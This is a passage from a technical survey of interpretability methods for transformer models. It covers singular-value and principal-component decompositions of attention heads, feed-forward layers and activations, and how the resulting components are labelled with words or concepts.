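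Word lists also lose much of a component's content. Millidge and Black built a search tool that embeds a set of words and finds the components with the highest cosine similarity to it. When they entered a component's own top words, the similarity to that component was only about 0.5. Part of the loss comes from translating words back into directions, but they could not explain all of it.

### Both sides of the pair

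In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) read both halves of each pair for all the heads in the first, sixth and last layers (numbered 0, 5 and 11) of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Ten of these 36 heads had a readable pattern, with none in layer 0, one in layer 5 and nine in layer 11. The words for the layer 5 head (head 10) came from politics and chemistry.

These are some of the pairs from layer 11, with the three highest-scoring words on each side:

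| Head | Molina's label for the head | Words read | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Jobs and industries | trading, trade, shoppers | Sales, retailers, shoppers |
| 11 | Identity (output similar to input) | burn, burning, burns | burns, burning, burn |
| 4 | Letters and numbers | ISTORY, hum, pots | H, H, h |
| 10 | First and last names | Chung, anke, IRE | Chennai, Carey, Carmen |
| 7 | None | our, ourselves, we | ourselves, ours, our |

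The read side can help explain a head whose purpose is unclear from the write side alone. Head 4, for example, writes single letters. One component that writes H reads "ISTORY", which is "HISTORY" without its first letter, so the head may be involved in spelling. But one example isn't enough to establish this, and most of the other read lists in head 4 look random.

Molina's lists also show how much the count of readable heads depends on the reader's judgment. Head 7 counts as unreadable because it lacks a theme for the whole head, even though one component maps "we" words to "our" words and another maps "am" and "myself" to "my" and "me". Head 10 counts as readable, but besides "Chennai, Carey, Carmen" it has components that write "curry, Cunningham, clam" and "Dwar, Dwarf, Das". The words in each list share an initial letter, but several of them are not names.

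A separate experiment supports some of the labels. Molina passed the embeddings of common nouns through each head's OV matrix, added the result to the original embedding and looked up the nearest words. In layer 11, head 4 turned "time" into "b", "k" and "2", while head 8, labelled as punctuation, turned each of "time", "life" and "world" into a comma, "the" and "and". In layer 0, most heads appeared to preserve the noun's meaning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding back the noun's own embedding would preserve its meaning even if the head's output were small.

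Molina's measurements also help explain why a few strange strings turned up on several perpendicular components in the feed-forward lists. In GPT-2 small, rare tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate" have the longest embeddings, and "at", "in" and "on" have the shortest. The token "soDeliveryDate" is among the top three written words in heads 0, 2, 5 and 7 of layer 11. It has no obvious connection with any of these heads and seems to appear because its embedding is long.

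In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) studied the larger Llama 2-7B. Before looking at any word lists, they ran the model on 1,000 sentences from each of several domains and measured how much every head contributed to the residual stream. Some heads mattered for code or for non-English text but hardly at all elsewhere. They then decomposed the OV matrices of these specialised heads.

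The components' top words matched the heads' domains. Head 25 of layer 17, a code head, has components for variable names ("userId", "filename"), Apple software ("iOS", "Xcode"), Java and Android. Head 17 of layer 19 has a component whose top words are forms of "return" and the Chinese character 返, which also means "return". This suggests that the component represents the word's meaning as well as its spelling. Among the non-English heads, head 6 of layer 23 promotes fragments of several languages, while head 17 of layer 13 has a component for Australia and another that mixes the pound sign with pieces of "Indonesia" and "Malaysia".

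This is better evidence than a word list alone, because the domain was fixed in advance and the reader could not invent one to suit the words. But Ferrando and Voita say only that "some" of the specialised heads are readable. They show ten components from four heads, about 2% of those heads' components, since each head in this model has up to 128.

### Word pairs for the query-key part

The query-key matrix scores pairs of positions, so describing it takes pairs of words. Each component of its SVD has a query direction and a key direction, and raises the attention score when the current word points along the query direction and the earlier word points along the key direction. Millidge and Black had much less success interpreting these components than those of OV matrices. They suspect that the query-key part mostly handles syntax and position, which would produce meaningless word lists. Molina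 found a few clear pairs in layer 0, such as one linking "self", "class" and "import" to "Python". In the last layer, the query directions had the same themes as the heads' OV matrices, but the key directions had no clear pattern.

Wu and colleagues use principal components only for the feed-forward layers. For attention heads they work with the individual columns of the query and key matrices, which they call neurons. If q_d and k_d are the d-th columns of W_Q and W_K, a word a with embedding e_a attends to a word b with a score proportional to

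Σ_d (e_a · q_d)(e_b · k_d)

LLaMA's heads have 128 dimensions, so the sum has 128 terms. Dar and colleagues had ranked word pairs by the whole sum, but Wu and colleagues found the top pairs redundant and went through the terms one at a time:

1. For each d, take the 100 words whose input embeddings score highest on q_d, and the 100 that score highest on k_d.
2. Form all 10,000 pairs of a query word and a key word.
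3. Compare the two words of each pair using GloVe, an older set of word vectors built from counts of which words occur near each other. Keep the pair if the cosine similarity is above a threshold.
4. Pool the pairs from all the columns and describe the head by the most frequent ones.

Each word's threshold is its average similarity to 1,000 frequent words plus 1.96 standard deviations, and a pair's similarity must exceed the higher of its two words' thresholds. The reasoning for the filter is that attention relates words within the same text, so a pair of words that rarely appear together is probably a by-product of polysemantic columns.

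The surviving pairs are hard to interpret as evidence because the filter keeps only words with similar GloVe embeddings, so any pair that passes will look related. If similarities follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of frequent words clear a given word's threshold by chance. Two unrelated lists of 100 words could then produce up to 250 plausible pairs out of 10,000. Requiring a pair to recur across many columns helps, but some words may recur only because their embeddings are long.

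The method also leaves out half of the pairs that raise the score. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so words at the bottom of both lists attend to each other just as strongly as words at the top. Nearly all the printed pairs are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show which word attends to the other.

LLaMA's position encoding also complicates the decomposition. It rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the position, so the head effectively has a different query-key matrix for every distance between two words. The sum above leaves out the rotation, so it is exact only at distance zero, but it remains a good approximation for the coordinates that rotate slowly. The rotation helps this method in one way, by making LLaMA's columns better defined than GPT-2's. In GPT-2, one can mix the columns of W_Q freely and undo the mixing in W_K,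 so single columns mean little. LLaMA's rotation rules out most such mixing.

The list for the fifth head of Vicuna's last layer has many pairs of first names and surnames ("eric=jack", "howard=russell"), along with "chicago=rome" and "d=g". The fourteenth head's list has "mysql=server" and "apache=kernel", but also "tin=wrapping" and pairs of Italian, Spanish and German function words. Wu and colleagues find many of the pairs insightful individually but concede that, taken together, "it cannot reflect such a concise concept as the feed-forward networks". A single pair of columns can reflect a clearer concept. In one head of the last layer, for example, dimension 62 links computer terms such as "icon" and "keyboard", or "git" and "curl".

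The lists do not provide a concept label for each head, but they can still be used to detect change. Wu and colleagues mainly use them this way, comparing heads before and after tuning.

### Channels between heads

Instead of asking which words a component favours, one can ask which later head reads it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, did this for a behaviour of GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". This is the indirect-object task. Three kinds of head do much of the work. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid, and mover heads copy the name they attend to. (Heads are numbered from zero by layer and then by position, so 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9. A third number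 picks out a component, also counted from zero.)

Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for how strongly one matrix feeds into another:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With an inhibition head's OV matrix as W₁ and a mover head's query-key matrix as W₂, the score should be high. In practice Merullo and colleagues found it too noisy to distinguish heads known to interact from random ones. So they replaced W₁ by one of its components at a time.

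For a single component, W₁ = σuvᵀ, and the formula becomes

CS = ‖vᵀW₂‖ / ‖W₂‖

The singular value cancels, so the score measures only how sensitive the later head is to the direction v, regardless of how strongly the earlier head writes it. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, a random direction would score about 1/√768, or 0.036. A score computed from the full matrix can obscure one strong connection because it combines 64 components, most of which connect to other parts of the model.

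The decomposed scores were much clearer. Component 8.6.2's score for composition with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for components of its head. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two that fed the inhibition heads.

Merullo and colleagues then checked whether the model uses these channels. They defined an inhibition score as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the top-scoring component from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7% to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 made little difference. They also tried keeping only one component in each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components with the highest composition scores, and to 0.04 when they kept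 those with the largest singular values.

That comparison shows that a method that ranks components by size can miss what a head is known to do. In the inhibition heads, the part that does the known job is not the part that writes most strongly, so someone who read only each head's first component would have missed it.

To find out what the channel carries, Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one write direction, on 100 prompts where the correct name came first and 100 where it came second. Scaling component 8.10.1 in one direction turned the mover head's attention away from the first name, and scaling it in the other turned attention away from the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the signal encodes position in a list. No single word obviously means "avoid the first one", so a label based on the top words in a vocabulary projection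 would probably fail or mislead.

Transferring the channel's values between prompts that differed only in which name was correct removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' scores, on average, but reversed the model's choice in only 35% of cases. A direction optimised for this purpose removed 111.5% of the gap and reversed the choice in 45.1% of cases, so the direction found in the weights comes fairly close to the best one known.

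The same channel affects another task. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a shopping list, repeated it in a new order with one item left out, and asked for the missing item. They set three inhibition components to every combination of values on a grid and recorded which item the mover head attended to. Each item had its own region of this three-dimensional space. At around nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to break up, which may partly explain why the model does badly on long lists. Setting the components to the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three items. With eight items, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The experimenters had to know the correct answer to choose the region, so the intervention shows how much the channel controls the output but is not a way to improve the model.

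Merullo and colleagues found a similar inhibition channel in Pythia-160m, a model of about the same size. But they found no dominant component in the case they tested where an earlier head feeds the keys of a later one. They also could not compute query and key composition cleanly for models with rotary position embeddings, which include the whole Llama family.

### Learned masks

Merullo and colleagues began with heads whose functions were already known. Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask to select the relevant components without that knowledge. They also used GPT-2 small, but decomposed the feed-forward matrices as well as the heads.

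Their first step was to fold the constant terms (biases) into the matrices. A head's value and output steps add constants as well as multiplying by weights, so they put a 1 in front of the stream vector and an extra row on top of the OV matrix:

[1, x] · (b ; W_OV) = b + x W_OV

Here b contains the constants. The extra row raises the maximum rank of an OV matrix from 64 to 65. It also changes the singular directions, so these components differ slightly from the ones that Millidge and Black or Molina examined. The query-key matrix gains an extra row and column, but its rank is still at most 64.

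Each singular direction then gets a mask value between 0 and 1. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the masks, to minimise

KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ mᵢ

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original ones. The second pushes masks toward zero. In OV and feed-forward matrices, masking a direction replaces its value with the one it would have had on a corrupted prompt, for example one with a different name. This keeps the later layers' inputs realistic, and it means that a direction stays unmasked only if it carries information specific to the task. For query-key matrices, Ahmad and colleagues scale the direction down instead, because mixing two prompts would blend two incompatible sets of attention scores.

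They trained masks for the indirect-object task and two others. In one, the model has to predict a pronoun that matches a name ("So David is a really great friend, isn't"). In the other, it has to predict a year later than one already given.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 77% |
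| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 86% |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which is fair when the answer is a pronoun. When the answer is a year, the masked model matches the original's answer only a third of the time, though this measure is harsh when many years would be correct. The remaining set is also large in absolute terms. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions in its heads and feed-forward layers, so the 9% kept for the indirect-object task would be roughly 3,200.

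Selecting directions with the learned masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the same number with the largest singular values, which agrees with what Merullo and colleagues saw in the inhibition heads. High mask values clustered in the mover and inhibition heads that earlier work had identified.

Inside head 9.6, another mover head, Ahmad and colleagues picked out three directions with high mask values and gave each a role. All three belong to the query-key matrix, so they affect where the head looks and not what it copies. The labels come from the attention scores each direction produces on the task's prompts, with no word lists involved:

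- Direction 7 separates people from actions. Names score 3.52 on average and verbs such as "went" and "gave" score −4.44.
- Direction 28 picks out names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one prompt "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second, while words like "the" stay low.
- Direction 1 responds to the first token of the text, which scores 20 to 25 times higher than any other.

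Labels based on real prompts avoid the problems of vocabulary projection, but they depend on the prompts. All the indirect-object sentences have nearly the same structure, with names, places and verbs in predictable positions. Direction 7 also scores objects highly, so "nouns versus verbs" would fit about as well as "people versus actions". Testing on other kinds of text could show which label fits better. Ahmad and colleagues find the same behaviour as direction 1's in other heads and on other tasks, so it is not specific to this task.

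The pronoun task gave a more direct test of OV components. Some of them write along directions that favour "he" or "she", and the amount written varies with the name in the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues replaced that amount with its average for the opposite gender and multiplied the singular value by up to 20. At the higher multiples, nearly all the predictions flipped. This confirms that the directions push predictions toward the pronouns they are labelled with. It is weaker evidence of how much the unmodified model relies on them, because a contribution scaled up 20 times could override many others.

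Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal argument for their assumption that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines. A mask can only keep or drop the directions that the SVD produces. If the model's real unit of computation lies between two of them, the mask has to keep both to capture it.

### From image encoders to language models

Image models face the labelling problem in a sharper form, because they have no vocabulary of output words. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, gets around this by training an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption end up close to each other in a shared space. SITH, a method for CLIP published in 2026, decomposes the OV matrices of the attention heads and describes each singular vector using concepts embedded in that space. Its labelling algorithm, COMP, looks for a sparse mix:

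v ≈ c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + cₖtₖ

where each t is the embedding of a concept and k is small.

A sparse mix identifies the words that make up a component and gives their proportions. In the earlier example, (2, 1) was the direction for bread and (1, 2) the direction for cheese, so the component (1, 1)/√2 equals 0.236 times bread plus 0.236 times cheese. A ranked list would also include "loaf", "loaves" and "Bread" if their embeddings were close to bread, but they add almost nothing to a sparse mix that already contains bread. The difference between v and the mix also shows how much of the component the description leaves out, which a list of the top ten words cannot show.

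The decomposition applies unchanged to language models, since their OV matrices have the same form. The fitting step also works with any collection of vectors in the right space, but a suitable collection is hard to find for a language model. Its output embeddings represent tokens, many of which are word fragments, and it has no text encoder that places a phrase like "legal disputes" directly in its residual stream. One could average the embeddings of related words or take directions from a sparse autoencoder, but the labels would then depend on how good those directions are.

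Even a good collection would describe only the kinds of concept it contains. The inhibition channel in GPT-2 small, for example, encodes which of two names to avoid, and a dictionary of objects and topics has no entry for that. A poor fit to the dictionary could indicate that such a component is unexplained. A ranked list can't indicate this because it always returns ten words, even when none of them fits.

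## Components of activations instead of weights

The inhibition heads of GPT-2 small showed that the strength of a direction in the weights is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. An activation decomposition measures this use directly. A researcher runs the model on a collection of texts, records the vectors that a layer, head or neuron writes, and takes their principal components.

### The covariance of a layer's output

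For a feed-forward layer, the two decompositions differ by one matrix. Let a be the column of activations of the layer's n neurons at one token, and let W hold their output vectors as rows, so that the layer writes y = Wᵀa. If ā is the average of a over all the tokens, the average output is ȳ = Wᵀā. Then y − ȳ = Wᵀ(a − ā), and the covariance of the output is

Cov(y) = E[(y − ȳ)(y − ȳ)ᵀ] = Wᵀ E[(a − ā)(a − ā)ᵀ] W = Wᵀ Σ W

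Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons' activations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and the other entries record which neurons tend to fire together. A weight decomposition without centring uses WᵀW, which is the same expression with the identity matrix in place of Σ. So the two are sure to agree only when the neurons fire independently and with equal variance. (For a particular W, other matrices Σ can happen to give the same directions.)

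Centring also differs, because an activation decomposition subtracts the average output over tokens, while Wu and colleagues subtract the average neuron. Their centred matrix matches WᵀΣW, up to a constant factor, under three assumptions that would be odd for a real layer: all neurons have equal variance, every pair of neurons is equally correlated, and the activations always add up to the same total.

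Suppose neuron 1 writes (3, 0) and neuron 2 writes (0, 1). The eigenvalues of WᵀW are 9 and 1, so the first principal component of the weights is (1, 0), with 90% of the variance. This example doesn't centre the weights, because centring only two neurons would leave a single direction. Now suppose each neuron's activation is either 0 or 1. An activation that is 1 on a fraction q of tokens has variance q(1 − q). If neuron 1 fires on 1% of tokens and neuron 2 on half of them, independently, their variances are 0.0099 and 0.25. The output then has a variance of 9 × 0.0099 = 0.089 along (1, 0) and 0.25 along (0, 1), so its first principal component is (0, 1), with 74% of the variance.

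The word lists change too. With butter (3, 2), flour (1, 3), Tuesday (2, −2) and verdict (−2, −1) as the vocabulary:

| What the decomposition uses | First direction | Share of variance | Top two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | (1, 0) | 90% | butter, Tuesday |
| Neuron 1 on for 1% of tokens, neuron 2 for 50% | (0, 1) | 74% | flour, butter |
| Both on for 50%, always together | (3, 1)/√10 | 100% | butter, flour |
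| Both on for 50%, never together | (3, −1)/√10 | 100% | Tuesday, butter |

In the last two rows, each neuron fires equally often and only the correlation differs. The output weights don't show which neurons fire together.

For any direction p of length 1, let v = Wp. The variance of the output along p splits into two factors:

Var(y · p) = ‖v‖² × Var(a · v/‖v‖)

An uncentred weight decomposition ranks directions by the first factor, and an activation decomposition ranks them by the product of the two. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split to attention layers, with the heads' combined outputs in place of neuron activations. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the leading components depended mostly on the second factor, how much the heads' outputs vary on text. The first factor, which comes from the output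 matrix, mattered more for the weakest components and caused much of the steep drop in their size.

### What each choice leaves out

In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 ranks first again once it fires on about 3% of tokens. If it responds to legal language, a researcher who samples court opinions might find that neuron 1 ranks first, while one who samples recipes might find that neuron 2 does. A weight decomposition avoids this problem because it needs no data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which introduced the SITH method for CLIP, cites the need for large image collections such as ImageNet as a reason to work from weights instead of activations.

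The choice between activations and weights matters most for rare behaviour. A neuron that fires once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the covariance of the activations, even if it writes strongly when it fires. Weights are therefore a better starting point for finding behaviour that ordinary text seldom triggers. Activations are the obvious choice for finding out what a layer mostly does on a given kind of text. A researcher can also run two models on the same text and decompose the difference between their activations.

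In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) measured how much the components depend on the data for attention heads in image models, including CLIP. They computed each head's principal components separately on several image datasets and matched the components between datasets by cosine similarity. Heads with a specialised role kept similar components across datasets. This is encouraging, though the texts given to a language model may differ from one another more than these image datasets do.

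### How far weights and activations agree

Staats and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices with the principal components of activations in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. For each weight matrix, they collected the vectors that enter it while the model processes text from Wikipedia or from books, and computed the eigenvectors of their covariance. They then measured the overlap of each input-side singular vector with these eigenvectors, defined as its largest inner product with any of them. A random direction would have an overlap of about 0.12 in BERT's 768 dimensions and 0.06 in Llama's 4,096.

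The overlap was high mainly where the singular values lay outside the range that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for random matrices. In the tenth block of BERT, the feed-forward input weights had overlaps above 0.5 for both the largest and the smallest singular values, and much lower overlaps in between. In the same block of Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices overlapped strongly with the activations for the largest singular values, while the attention-output matrices barely overlapped with them for any singular values. The feed-forward output weights overlapped with the activations for both the largest and the smallest singular values in Pythia, but hardly at all in Llama.

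Checkpoints from Pythia's training show that this alignment is learned, since there was none at the start. After 1,000 updates, the directions with the largest singular values in every type of matrix had begun to line up with the activations, but the attention-output matrix later lost most of this overlap. In the feed-forward output weights, the directions with the smallest singular values began to overlap with the activations only late in training.

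The input side is a sensible place to look for agreement. If W = U S Pᵀ, then

Cov(y) = P (S Uᵀ Σ U S) Pᵀ

The columns of P are therefore also the principal components of the output exactly when the detector readings a · u₁, a · u₂ and so on are uncorrelated on the chosen texts. Even then, their order can change, because the variance along pᵢ is sᵢ² Var(a · uᵢ).

An overlap of 0.5 is far above chance, but it means that only a quarter of the singular vector's squared length lies along the closest eigenvector, so even the "high" overlaps fall well short of agreement. A low overlap doesn't prove disagreement, because if the neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variance, any set of perpendicular directions would serve as eigenvectors. The overlap could be close to chance even though the two decompositions agreed perfectly.

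It would be surprising if thousands of Llama's neurons behaved like that. The principal components of what its feed-forward layers write on real text probably differ a lot from those of their output weights. Computing both sets for the same layer would settle this, but Staats and colleagues did not do so. If the older LLaMA models used by Wu and colleagues are similar, the word lists from that work describe what the neurons can write, which may not be what they usually write.

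There is a theoretical reason to expect some connection for attention heads. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, consider a head that has to attend whenever the current word contains one feature, x₁, and an earlier word contains another. They prove that training such a head gives a query-key matrix of rank one, whose query-side singular vector is proportional to

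(X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x₁

where the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the current word. If the features spread evenly in every direction, X Xᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points along x₁ itself.

When they don't, the singular vector points elsewhere. If bread at (2, 1) and cheese at (1, 2) are the only features, X Xᵀ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and a head that detects bread gets a singular vector along (2, −1). This vector is perpendicular to cheese, so the head doesn't respond to cheese, but its cosine similarity with bread is only 0.6. With the four-word vocabulary above, its top word would be "Tuesday". Multiplying by X Xᵀ turns (2, −1) into (6, 3), which points along bread. So even a singular vector that separates one feature from the others may need correcting for the spread of the features before anyone reads words from it, and that spread has to be estimated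 from activations.

In a small trained model, the misalignment was milder than in this example. Franco and colleagues made the features about as uneven as they estimated GPT-2's to be, and the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. They could not check this in a real language model, whose true features are unknown, so they split the attention scores of Pythia-160M on the indirect-object task into contributions from each singular pair. One to four pairs were typically enough to account for a head's attention to a word, often including some with the smallest singular values. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few pairs. The directions in the weights therefore seem meaningful for these heads, but activations are needed to find out which ones matter on a given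 text.

### One component for each neuron in CLIP

Activation components can also describe a single neuron. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, did this for the feed-forward neurons of CLIP's image encoder. These neurons have almost no direct effect on the output, and deleting one often changes little because other neurons compensate. The researchers therefore measured what they call the second-order effect, which passes from a neuron through each later attention head and then directly to the output.

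For a neuron with output vector w, each later head h, followed by the final projection, turns w into a fixed vector r_h. The second-order effect on an image is

φ = Σ_h (Σᵢ mᵢ A_hᵢ) r_h

where mᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i of the image and A_hᵢ is the attention that head h pays to that position. Only the numbers in brackets depend on the image. If every head turned w into the same direction, one direction would describe the neuron completely. The heads differ, so Gandelsman and colleagues took the images with the largest effects from a set of about 5,000 and used the first principal component of those effects.

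In layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model, the first component of a neuron's second-order effect explained 48.2% of the variance in that effect, compared with 11.0% for the first component of the neuron's total indirect effect. Replacing the second-order effect of every neuron in a layer with its first component plus a constant hardly changed the model's accuracy at classifying images, so the remaining variance apparently matters little for that task.

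They turned the component into text with matching pursuit, which builds a sparse mix one item at a time. It picks the text whose CLIP embedding best matches the component, removes the part that the chosen texts explain, and repeats with what is left. The candidates were either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. The top words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects showed both cars and boats. A single principal component can therefore be as polysemantic as the neuron it summarises.

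The short descriptions are less complete than a reader might conclude from the accuracy results, because accuracy came close to the original only with 128 texts per neuron, and a reader sees only the top four. This model's output space has 512 dimensions, so 128 texts chosen from tens of thousands could probably reconstruct most of almost any direction, even one with no clear meaning.

A better test of the words is whether they can be used to fool the model. Gandelsman and colleagues found words linked to the wrong class through CLIP's neurons, had a language model write image descriptions containing them, and generated images from the descriptions. Between 5% and 23% of the images made CLIP mistake one class for another, depending on the pair of classes. With words chosen simply by similarity to the wrong class, at most 5% did. The difference is within the noise for some pairs but large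 for dogs and deer, at 22.7% against 3.3%. This is good evidence that at least some of the unexpected words describe real associations in the model.

### Matching heads to words

The first principal component summarises some attention heads well and others badly. Basile and colleagues used matching pursuit to describe both the full output of each head in the last four layers of a CLIP model and its first component alone. For some heads the two descriptions were nearly the same, but for others they shared only a broad theme. In the larger image models they studied, the first component explained about half of a head's variance in early layers but about 10% in late ones.

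*Head Pursuit*, by the same first authors, skips the principal components and looks for words in the head's output directly. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, study heads in language models and in vision-language models, which take in images but write text. The procedure for a language model is:

1. Run the model on many prompts and record the head's output, averaged over the tokens of each prompt.
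2. Take the inner product of each recorded vector with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Pick the token whose inner products have the largest total size across all prompts.
3. Fit every recorded vector as a mix of the tokens picked so far, and subtract the fit.
4. Repeat the search on what is left.

PCA would explain more of the variance than Head Pursuit with the same number of directions, but its directions would still need labels, while each Head Pursuit direction already corresponds to a word. In Mistral-7B, with trivia questions as prompts, head 27 of layer 18 gave "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", and head 14 of layer 25 gave the names of five months. Subtracting the fit also avoids repetition. For a nationality head, ordinary vocabulary projection listed "American", "Americans" and "America", while Head Pursuit gave five different nationalities.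 The selection step uses plain inner products, so it also favors long embeddings unless all embeddings are first scaled to the same length.

The same procedure can be used to search for heads that handle a given concept. Basile and colleagues restricted the vocabulary to country names and ranked the heads by how much of their variance these words explained. Reversing the sign of the output of the top 8 heads (0.8% of the total) clearly reduced Mistral's score on questions whose answer is a country, and reduced its score on other questions less. Reversing heads selected by vocabulary projection reduced both scores equally, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

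The effects on image captions were larger. For the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Basile and colleagues selected 16 heads for each concept and either reversed their outputs or multiplied them by five. The table shows how often words for the concept then appeared in the captions, relative to the unmodified model:

| Concept | Intervention | Head Pursuit | Vocabulary projection | Random heads |
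|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Reversed | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Colours | Multiplied by 5 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Sentiments | Reversed | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| Sentiments | Multiplied by 5 | 4.97 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Quantities | Reversed | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Quantities | Multiplied by 5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A standard measure of caption quality stayed at 83% or more of its original value in all the Head Pursuit rows, so the model was still describing the pictures. Results for toxic text were more mixed. Reversing 32 heads chosen by Head Pursuit cut the number of toxic responses from Mistral by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another, compared with 29% and 32% for heads chosen by vocabulary projection. With 8 heads, vocabulary projection did slightly better on the second set.

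These experiments are strong evidence that the method finds the right heads, but weaker evidence for the individual words, because the intervention reverses everything a head outputs, including any part the words don't describe. Reversing only the part of the output that lies along the chosen words would test the description.

### Components of the whole residual stream

In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) decomposed the residual stream as a whole in six language models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt gave five worked examples of a task, such as matching words to their antonyms or countries to their capitals, followed by a question. They collected the stream at every token and layer for 200 prompts per task, scaled each vector to length 1 and computed 30 principal components. These explained 40% to 90%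 of the variance, although the streams have thousands of dimensions.

Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They measured effective rank, which was about 90% of the number of dimensions for residual streams and feed-forward outputs, and about 60% for attention outputs. But effective rank is calculated from the singular values, not their squares, so many weak components together can make it high. If one singular value is 10 and 99 others are 1, the first component explains about half the variance, yet the effective rank is 88 out of 100. The texts also differ, since Wang and colleagues used 10 million vectors from general text, whereas Lee and Vijayan's prompts all repeat one format.

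The weak components also affect the model's predictions. To recover 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's predictive performance, Wang and colleagues needed 96.9% of the components for the residual stream, 95.3% for feed-forward outputs, and 39.1% for attention outputs. A short list of labelled components can therefore describe an attention layer much more completely than a feed-forward layer.

Lee and Vijayan did not label their components with words. They tested whether each one takes part in the task by fitting

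answer = α · query + β · separator + γ

where each term is the coordinate of that token's stream along the component, and the separator is the marker between question and answer. They fitted this for every layer and component, with 1,000 examples per task. The three best fits for each model and task explained 65% to 99% of the variance in the answer's coordinate on average, and almost none after the answers were shuffled.

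They conclude that these components encode concepts such as "antonym" and that the models solve the tasks by vector algebra. The fits alone don't establish this. For example, the residual stream may drift over the course of a prompt, which would make the coordinates of a query and its answer rise and fall together regardless of the words. Shuffling the answers removes both this pattern and any real relation between the words, so it can't distinguish between them. A stricter control would shuffle answers only among examples at the same position in the prompt. Calling a component "antonym" would also require showing that it fits the other tasks badly.

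Lee and Vijayan's intervention is more informative. In four of the models, they doubled the coordinates of the last separator before the missing answer along the three best-fitting components, in five middle or late layers. This changed 70% to 100% of answers, except for Gemma 3 27B on the product-company task, where it changed only 9%. Changes of the same size along the three worst-fitting components altered at most 25% of answers. So the models depend on the best-fitting components. But Lee and Vijayan counted only whether the answer changed, and disrupting a direction that marks where an answer should begin could also change it. If the models add vectors to find the answer, the new answer should be predictable from the size and direction of the change in coordinates.

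## Turning a component into a concept label

Most of these decompositions produce a list of words, and a person or a language model must then decide what the words have in common. The result depends on how many of the words a label must fit and how readily the annotator will say that the words have nothing in common.

### Labelling by hand

Millidge and Black examined the top 40 components of the feed-forward input weights in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. The 960 components took them about six hours, or 22 seconds each. They counted a component as interpretable if roughly 70% to 80% of the tokens in its list fitted one theme. They rejected lists with two clear themes and usually rejected lists that only hinted at a broad theme. By this standard, the share of interpretable components rose almost steadily with depth. Within a layer, the components just after the first were interpretable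 most often, and later ones less often.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) set a much looser standard. They gave graduate students the top 30 words of single neurons' output vectors. A pattern had to cover only four of the words, and the students could record several patterns for the same vector. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average. At that pace, one annotator would need 1,360 hours for the 9,600 word lists that Wu and colleagues produced for each model, compared with 60 hours at Millidge and Black's pace.

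Four words out of 30 is 13%, so a list that meets the students' standard for having a concept could fail Millidge and Black's test by a wide margin. A percentage of "interpretable" components means little without the rule used to judge them.

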